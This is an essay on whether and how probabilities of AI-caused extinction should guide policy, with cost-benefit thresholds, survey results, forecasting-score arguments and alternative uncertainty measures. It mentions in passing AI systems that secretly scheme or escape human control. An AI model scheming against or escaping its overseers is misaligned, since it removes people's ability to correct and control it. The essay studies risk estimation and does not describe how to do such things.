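We can calculate how high a probability must be to justify a particular action. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of acting, and *r* the share of the chance that the action removes. Without the action, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*pL*. Acting is therefore better if

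*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*.

Subtracting (1 − *r*)*pL* from both sides gives *C* < *rpL*, and dividing by *rL* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Mueller and Stewart applied this formula to US spending on homeland security and related intelligence, which by 2009 was about $75 billion a year higher than before the 2001 attacks. They assumed, generously in their view, that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. For a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York, with losses of $5 trillion, the threshold is 75 / (0.45 × 5,000), or about one such attack every thirty years. If the chance were 1% a year, the extra spending would prevent an expected annual loss of only $22.5 billion, too little to justify its cost. Mueller and Stewart add that people who think such an attack dangerously likely should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism specifically.

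Suppose a $10 billion research programme would remove a tenth of the chance of human extinction from AI. If the loss is valued at $8 quadrillion, which is a million dollars for each of eight billion people and nothing for future generations, the programme is worth funding when the chance of extinction is above $10 billion / (0.1 × $8 quadrillion), or 1 in 80,000. A person who thinks the chance is 1% and a person who thinks it is 10% should both support the programme, so the difference between their estimates does not affect this decision.

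Suppose governments could halt the development of more powerful AI, and the halt would remove half the chance of extinction. Lost growth, delayed medicines and enforcement would cost 2% of *L*, or $160 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. The threshold probability of extinction is then 0.02*L* / 0.5*L*, or 4%, so someone who puts the probability at 10% should support the halt and someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it.

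| Chance of extinction | Expected benefit of the programme (cost: $10 billion) | Expected benefit of the halt (cost: $160 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | $27 million | $133 million |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 3% | $24 trillion | $120 trillion |
| 5% | $40 trillion | $200 trillion |
| 10% | $80 trillion | $400 trillion |

The first row uses the public's median answer in the "1 in X" format, 1 in 30 million, and at that probability neither action is justified. The public's answer in percent, 2%, would justify the programme many times over. The choice between 1% and 10% can therefore make no difference to a decision that depends heavily on whether the probability is 2% or 1 in 30 million. For the halt, even small differences matter. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3%, which is too low to justify it. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys often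 gave a median of 5%, which is high enough, though the surveys also counted outcomes other than extinction.

Most of the inputs are as uncertain as the probability. If the research programme removed one ten-thousandth of the chance, its threshold would rise to 1.25%, and the difference between 1% and 10% would matter for that decision too. If the loss from the halt were 5% of *L*, its threshold would be 10%. The essay that called a 5% chance more than enough to justify trying to get AI paused is right on the figures in the table, but it would be wrong if the loss were 3% of *L*, because the threshold would then be 6%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about a halt because they disagree about what AI would do for medicine. The plane that half its engineers distrust is an easier case, because a passenger who stays on the ground usually gives up little and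 avoids the whole risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If this is true of a halt, *r* is negative and no probability is high enough to justify one. They prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which can be justified without estimating the risk. A reader replied that anyone who finds the forecasts so unreliable cannot be confident that restrictions would raise the risk either. The reader added that governments should also check whether their policies would still be good if the risk were high.

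The threshold shows whether an action is worthwhile, but not how much to spend on it. Suppose that every further $10 billion of research removes a tenth of the remaining chance of extinction. If that chance starts at 1%, it is worth spending up to $640 billion, and if it starts at 10%, up to $860 billion. A probability ten times as high raises the budget by only about a third, because each $10 billion reduces the risk by less than the one before. If the returns fell more slowly, the probability would make more difference.

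The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) reached similar conclusions with a fuller model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They asked how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI that can do all valuable work better than people, and found that the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low. If nothing could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer to do without the technology. That preference depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. If well-being levels off as wealth grows, no amount of growth makes up for a substantial risk of extinction. If well-being can rise without limit, enough growth can outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it.

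### Levi's "serious possibility"

People who say "even one percent" sometimes mean only that nobody can rule the disaster out. The philosopher Isaac Levi had a precise concept for this, which he called "serious possibility", the same phrase that had caused so much trouble in the estimate on Yugoslavia. He devoted a 1979 essay, *Serious possibility*, to the concept and used it throughout his later work.

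According to Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, people trying to answer a question already take some things as settled, which he calls their full beliefs. An answer is a serious possibility for a person exactly when it is consistent with all of that person's full beliefs. Serious possibility has no degrees. People then use probabilities to distinguish between the answers they have not ruled out.

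For example, a detective who fully believes that the butler was abroad on the night of a murder might give the cook a 90% chance of being guilty and the gardener 10%. The gardener's guilt is as much a serious possibility as the cook's. If a photograph then shows the butler at the house that night, the detective has to give up that full belief before the butler can become a suspect. Olsson, in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, a collection of essays on Levi's philosophy, attributes a similar view to the earlier philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that people see no point in inquiring into what they already believe until something surprising makes them doubt it.

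In Levi's sense, the members of Kent's Board agreed after all, because even those who gave the lowest odds had not ruled out an attack.

The concept also helps explain some arguments about AI. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and one who gives it 10% both regard it as a serious possibility. A critic who takes it as settled that people can always switch a machine off doesn't regard it as one. If the critic debates the right percentage with either researcher, they probably won't resolve their disagreement. They would do better to discuss whether people can always switch the machine off.

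However, a serious possibility may be too improbable to justify any action. A large asteroid hitting the Earth next year is a serious possibility, but few people would evacuate a city because of it. The $10 billion programme is justified only if the probability is above 1 in 80,000, and Levi's concept can't show whether it is. Somebody who argues that "nobody can rule it out, so we must act" has left out the costs of acting.

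Levi also allowed for people who can't settle on a single probability. He represented their beliefs by a set of probabilities and recommended that they consider only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. Suppose a minister can only narrow the chance of extinction to between 1% and 10%. The research programme is better than doing nothing at every value in that range, so the minister should fund it. The halt is better than no halt above 4% and worse below, so halting and not halting are both permissible, and the minister needs some other reason to choose between them.

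### Probabilities too small to count

The threshold falls as the loss grows. If counting everyone who might ever live makes *L* a trillion times larger, the $10 billion programme is worth its cost at a probability of about 1 in 80 quadrillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else.

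Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. Tarsney defines it as the view that a person should give up any certain benefit for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough benefit. The problem also appears in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

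Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in the eighteenth century to solve the St. Petersburg paradox. In that game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays you $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so the total is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. A person who ignores every outcome less likely than one in a million counts only the first 19 tosses and values the game at $19.

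It is hard to state a rule for ignoring small probabilities that doesn't lead to strange results. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any such rule depends on how people divide up the possibilities. For example, someone could divide a 1% chance of AI catastrophe evenly among 20,000 detailed scenarios, each with its own date and cause. Each scenario would have a 1 in 2 million chance, so a person who ignores everything below one in a million would ignore all of them, and therefore the entire 1% chance.

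Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise another problem. Suppose you can trade a guaranteed reward for a 99.9% chance of a vastly larger one, then trade that for a slightly smaller chance of something vastly larger again, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 14,000 of them your chance of winning anything is less than one in a million. A person who ignores such small chances has to refuse a trade at some point, even though it offers far more at almost the same odds. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call the willingness to keep trading forever recklessness. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for discounting small probabilities either brings back fanatical conclusions or leads to circular preferences.

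*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends Monton by proposing that people combine similar outcomes before discounting any of them. Drivers face a one in a million chance of death for every 500 miles, or 1 in 500 million per mile. A driver who considered each mile separately would never wear a seatbelt, but the lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, which nobody should ignore. Similarly, the 20,000 AI scenarios would count together as a 1% chance. The essay also gives some contrived cases where this approach still fails, such as a gamble with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times as valuable as the last.

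The dispute matters less for "even one percent" than the comparison with Pascal suggests, because 1% isn't tiny. Many people insure their homes against less likely events. The same essay cites an estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000, and treats even that reduction as too large to ignore. Monton's rule would matter if the true chance were closer to the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million.

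It may also be relevant to individual donors. If the $10 billion programme removes a tenth of a 1% risk, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. A donor who pays for a millionth of it, $10,000, has about a one in a billion chance of making the difference. The essay argues that donors should evaluate their contribution as part of the whole programme, as drivers should evaluate a lifetime of wearing a seatbelt. A commenter objects that drivers control their own future choices, whereas a donor has little influence over what everyone else spends.

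### What the Harvard audience answered

If people use probabilities only to say that a danger has passed a threshold, those with fairly low estimates should be almost as willing to make it a priority as those with high ones. A March 2026 survey at Harvard covered both estimates and priorities, so it allows a rough test.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of people who came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin. The last 13 minutes went to the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event.

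One question used AI Impacts' wording for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, and added the assumption that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, each with a verbal label. They also rated their confidence in that answer and how much they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

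| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Probability of 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in the probability | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

Kestin and Soares did not publish how the people in each probability range answered the question about priority, but the totals show the minimum overlap. Before the event, 43% of the audience gave a probability below 40%, and only 7% did not agree that the risk should be a priority. So at least 36% of the audience, more than four fifths of those with the lower estimates, gave a probability below 40% and still agreed. Similarly, at least 56% strongly agreed without being very confident in their number. Many people evidently felt surer about the priority than about the probability, as the threshold reading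 predicts.

Other results fit that reading less well. Strong agreement rose by 12 percentage points while the average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, so people may care more about a danger as they come to think it more likely. The talk could also have raised both answers separately. Simple agreement had little room to rise because it started at 93%.

The survey also can't test the claim about one percent. Its lowest range was "under 5%", which includes both 1% and 1 in 30 million, and there is no way to tell how many of the people who chose it agreed with the statement about global priority. A person can agree with that statement without accepting any particular sacrifice, so it resembles the research programme in the examples above more than the halt.

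The audience was also unusual, because people had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death. Half of them are missing from the matched results, and some may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the speaker, who co-wrote the paper. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement about priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Neither figure comes with a probability estimate from the same people, so it is unclear whether those who disagreed thought the risk was lower or thought it would have to be higher to be a priority.

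A better test would give people the probability instead of asking for it. Researchers could tell randomly chosen groups to assume a 1%, 10% or 30% chance of extinction, then ask whether they support a $10 billion research programme and a halt that costs more than a year of the world's output. If support for the programme were the same in all three groups but support for the halt rose sharply between 1% and 10%, people would be using the probability much as the formula does. If support for the halt were also the same at 1% and 30%, they would be treating all three numbers as the same warning.

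## The dispute over whether to give a number for AI catastrophe

The threshold formula needs a probability, and people disagree about whether anyone can supply one for AI catastrophe. The argument resumed in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called that figure "a hunch with a percent sign". (Shendruk also misreported Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which would make the claim much stronger.) Some critics object to any number at all, while others have a high estimate of their own but object to the habit of asking for one.

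### Three ways to reach a probability

Shendruk relies on the 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't mind if academics or companies do so for AI, but they object to using the results in public policy. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification, and a forecaster's guess isn't one. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI risk.

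A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Insurers have to decide which drivers count as similar, but a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, citing the philosopher Alan Hájek, adds that calling the number a personal belief doesn't remove the difficulty. The forecaster still has to decide whether to treat AI catastrophe as new technology going wrong or as something without precedent, and the two descriptions suggest different numbers.

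A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable model, as researchers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as size increases, so they can extrapolate to an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for AI, where the outcome depends on future technology and on what governments do.

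The remaining basis for a number is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters who rely on judgment can't show how they reached their figure, so they ask people to trust it because of their record on other questions. But the 2022 tournament showed that well-informed people's judgments about AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't use a good record to decide whose estimate to believe.

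### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For F to have a 95% chance of the better score, they would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

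They calculate this from G's minimum, *ε*, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ on only a share *ε* of the events, and on those events F's average advantage is roughly *ε* with the logarithmic score and *ε*² with the Brier score. Over all events, the advantage is therefore about *ε*² (0.0001) or *ε*³ (0.000001). Individual scores vary far more than that by chance, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*), which is smaller than the advantage only if *N* is at least on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score or 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score.

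However, this assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that each has separate luck. If they forecast the same events, nearly all the luck cancels out. When the true chance is 60%, both forecast 60% and get the same penalty whatever happens. We only need the difference between their scores, which is zero on 99% of the questions.

For an event with a true chance *p* below *ε*, G's expected extra Brier penalty is (*ε* − *p*)². Averaged over all events, this comes to *ε*³/3. The variance of the difference is about *ε*⁴/3, or three in a billion, instead of 0.1. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the expected difference has to be about 1.64 standard deviations:

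√*N* × *ε*³/3 > 1.64 × √(*ε*⁴/3), so *N* > 8/*ε*².

With *ε* at 0.01, that is about 80,000 questions. The same method gives about 110,000 for the logarithmic score. (Both are approximate and a little low, because so few of the rare events happen.)

| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions with a true chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
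| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |

A thousand rare events are enough to catch G's exaggeration. If G gives each of them a 1% chance, about ten should happen. But their true chances average 0.5%, so about five will happen, and there is only a 3% chance of ten or more. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events that really have a one in a million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were correct, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

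Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect such overestimates, but detecting them would take a lot of work. Catching a forecaster who never gives a probability below 0.01% would take about a hundred thousand rare events, and the Good Judgment Project data cover only 380 questions of all kinds. Even a perfect record on rare events such as bank failures and earthquakes would not show that a forecaster can judge the chance of human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument, which doesn't depend on their sample sizes, with the example of someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

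Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters have a reason to give high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who says zero for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what we mean by the person's belief. But anyone who wants to compare the cost of prevention with the expected loss needs the average, so 3.4% is not an exaggeration in this example.

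### What numbers bring into the open

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied within a month. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) points out that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. They also rely on a number when they remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. This implies that the highest estimate they would call optimistic is around 0.015%, which is much more informative than "low".

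Hickman gives an example of how numbers reveal a disagreement. You think the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million, and I think it is 10%. We agree that we would worry more if a cyberattack that used AI shut down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, you would go up to one in a thousand, while I would go up only to 10.2%, because I had already given the attack an 80% chance and you had given it 1%. We could now argue about cyberattacks, where evidence is easier to find.

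The figures in this example contain a mistake that helps Hickman's argument. If you give the attack a 1% chance and would put extinction at one in a thousand after it, your overall estimate has to be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million you started with. Nobody would have noticed the contradiction if you had said that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and would become "somewhat less unlikely" after an attack.

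Numbers also let readers follow how an opinion changes over time. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They gave 45% by 28 January, when President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase Kent had forbidden. They gave 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspaper readers at the time would have found one article saying that Russia probably wouldn't attack and another saying flatly that it wouldn't.

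But the question about Ukraine had a deadline and an answer, so scores could show which forecasters had judged well. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction this way. Hickman proposes judging people on nearer-term questions about AI instead, and trusting them less if the speed of progress keeps surprising them. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones, but unlike Hickman, they don't think a good record on milestones makes someone's forecasts of catastrophe more credible. The tournament's early results support their view, since accuracy on the first questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk.

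A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, tries to narrow that gap by forecasting disasters of different sizes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the project, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Researchers will be able to score the forecasts of smaller losses and perhaps learn something about the larger ones, as they do with asteroids. The comparison is limited because a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, while an AI that escapes human control may have little in common with a billion pounds' worth of AI fraud.

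The Cosmos Institute essay argues that if p(doom) is a rough guide, people should stop putting it into calculations of expected value, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for one. This is too strict, since even a range as wide as 1% to 10% justifies the $10 billion research programme. The essay is more convincing when it points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer measures that are easy to reverse, and set limits on harms they can observe.

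### What listeners infer from an expert's figure

Even if a researcher can defend 10% as a credence, listeners may take it for something else. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, writes that among people who discuss AI risk regularly, a 20% chance of extinction means something like "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Other people mostly meet probabilities in rain forecasts, polls and the odds of surviving surgery, so when an AI researcher states one, they assume it came from a similar procedure. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who says your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of collapsing and later admits to having guessed. You would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number.

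Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes the same complaint about Hubinger. Gold grants that subjective probabilities help technical people compare their beliefs, but thinks that stating a number publicly implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. He also points out that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the colleague who resigned, each have less than ten years of professional experience. Their short careers hardly matter if Gold is right that no field has a record of predicting such events, because longer careers wouldn't have given them one.

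Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and to warn people without a "made-up probability". His example of an acceptable warning is that AI poses "serious risks", but readers will fill in their own odds for that phrase, as the Board's members did for "serious possibility" in 1951. Valentine's point would be easier to meet. Hubinger could have added a sentence saying that 10% was his own judgment, that no model or data produced it, and that well-informed colleagues gave figures many times lower or higher. That sentence might not reach many people, though, judging by how journalists treated Hinton's "wild guess".

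### The habit of asking for p(doom)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks extinction is very likely, and Shendruk lists his p(doom) as above 95%. But he dislikes the question, and *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his reasons. He objects that the number is ambiguous and that most people have had no training in calibration. He also doubts that turning a vague intuition into a number helps anyone think, and says he avoids doing it himself. Finally, he complains that people trade the number at parties as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts that the number should rest on.

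Yudkowsky would prefer to ask people what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction, rather than ask for their p(doom). Someone who answers "a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States enforce together" reveals more about their views than someone who answers "80%". But commenters soon found the word "prevent" unclear. No policy reduces the chance of extinction to zero, so one of them asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that leaves a 50%, 10% or 1% chance. His question therefore needs a probability too, unless people agree to leave that chance vague.

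The same discussion includes two different attitudes among people who work on AI safety. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, once refused to give an interviewer a figure, saying that he had little confidence in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. One commenter says they constantly estimate the chance of an AI takeover under different assumptions, such as whether the AI is secretly scheming and whether the leading company has a three-year lead. Someone who does this uses the numbers to choose what to work on, which is good evidence that the credences are real, but they are about specific situations rather than doom in general.

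The complaint about astrological signs is one version of a common charge that a high p(doom) has become a mark of group membership. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in the AI safety community, claiming a high figure seems to signal a person's identity and commitment to the cause. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread describes people with a high p(doom) saying that those with a low one should be ignored, and people with a low p(doom) saying the same about those with a high one. Over time, each group would lose its dissenting members, and its average estimate would become more extreme.

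All of this is testimony from people who know the community, and nobody has measured how often it happens. The numbers may also be sincere. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a simpler process: people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A group formed this way would have a high average p(doom) even if every member stated exactly what they believed. An outsider could still guess someone's group from their number, even if that person didn't mean to signal it.

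Estimates may also converge because forecasters conform to one another. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament could earn rewards for predicting what other forecasters would say, because outcomes in 2100 would be known too late to pay them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the published medians now give everyone an obvious starting number, so later estimates may move closer together without new evidence. A convention in Lewis's sense would form this way.

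*In partial defence of p(doom)* admits most of this, including that people may guess at each other's guesses, and doesn't recommend spreading the term. Its defence is that most people have never heard the arguments about AI risk, and asking for a probability is a quick way to start discussing them. Someone who answers "20%" can then explain why. A commenter adds that the question quickly separates people whose estimates are below 1%, around 20% and above 90%. Those are only three rough categories, and "very unlikely", "quite possible" and "almost certain" would separate them nearly as well. The defence also applies only to private conversation, where the listener can ask a follow-up question, so it doesn't answer Valentine's and Gold's objection to figures on the news.

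Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of estimates is even a good way to start a conversation. He writes that people make predictions for many reasons, such as small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to make a better decision. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast could have been perfect and still useless, because the planners had not asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of AI catastrophe was exactly 10% would still not know what kind of catastrophe to prevent.

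### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks one number cannot express both randomness and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends two further measures from a 1970s mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

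Lohn explains them with a six-sided die that you are about to roll. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- Your belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of one side with a star.
- Its plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star.
- Its probability, judging by the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, represents your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen. Belief, plausibility and probability would be the same if you had seen all six sides.

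Lohn writes an expert's opinion on AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). The die would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*). This calculation leaves out ignorance, so experts who say "25%" could have very different levels of it.

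| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The expert in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The expert in the middle row has almost no evidence either way, and the little there is points against catastrophe by three to one. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" may hold the opinion in the bottom row and be expressing what he calls belief as a probability.

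The bottom row also shows a weakness in the formula. If an expert has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100%, which hardly anyone in that position would accept. If we instead divided the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability in the middle row would be 49.9%, and the top two rows would no longer both give 25%.

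Still, the three numbers can show what a disagreement is about. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and Lohn takes the two groups' estimates of extinction to be 25% and 0.1%. The worried group could hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe, and the 250-fold difference would come entirely from how much evidence they saw against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this. Judging by their arguments, he expects that the worried group had a higher *C* and the sceptics a higher *N*, but nobody asked either group for these values.

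The results also depend heavily on choices an analyst makes afterwards. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. A minister could therefore receive figures that differ by about a factor of ten from the same two conversations. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers. Lohn describes another method for that case.

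Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be worse at estimating them because they have had less practice. Belief and plausibility are also harder to check than a probability. Somebody can turn over the hidden sides of a real die and count the stars, but there is no equivalent check for AI. Even a long series of events with known outcomes wouldn't show whether an expert who gave 0.1% for belief and 99.7% for plausibility had chosen well, since almost any frequency lies between those two values. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies, because nobody can score either number.

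A three-number answer can show, as a single figure cannot, whether a speaker who says "ten percent" has a definite credence or is admitting ignorance. The first speaker would answer something like [0.1, 0.9, 0] and the second something like [0.001, 0.009, 0.99], where the last number represents uncertainty. Experts can also make that distinction without decimals. Lohn's simplest advice to policymakers is to keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe, which experts can answer in a few sentences.

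Lohn sees the familiarity of the words "belief" and "plausibility" as an advantage, but they could confuse readers because people already use them in other senses, as Kent found with "possible". A newspaper could report that an expert considers human extinction 99.7% plausible, when the expert meant that almost nothing is known. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may push governments towards more aggressive action.

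Researchers could test whether the extra numbers carry information by asking experts for each number separately, then asking again some weeks later in a different order. If an expert's probability agreed with their *C*, *N* and *I* under some fixed rule, and they gave about the same answers the second time, the expert would at least have a stable opinion to report. If an expert said 25% both times but moved from [0.25, 0.75, 0] to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], they would be repeating the 25% out of habit and making up the other numbers.
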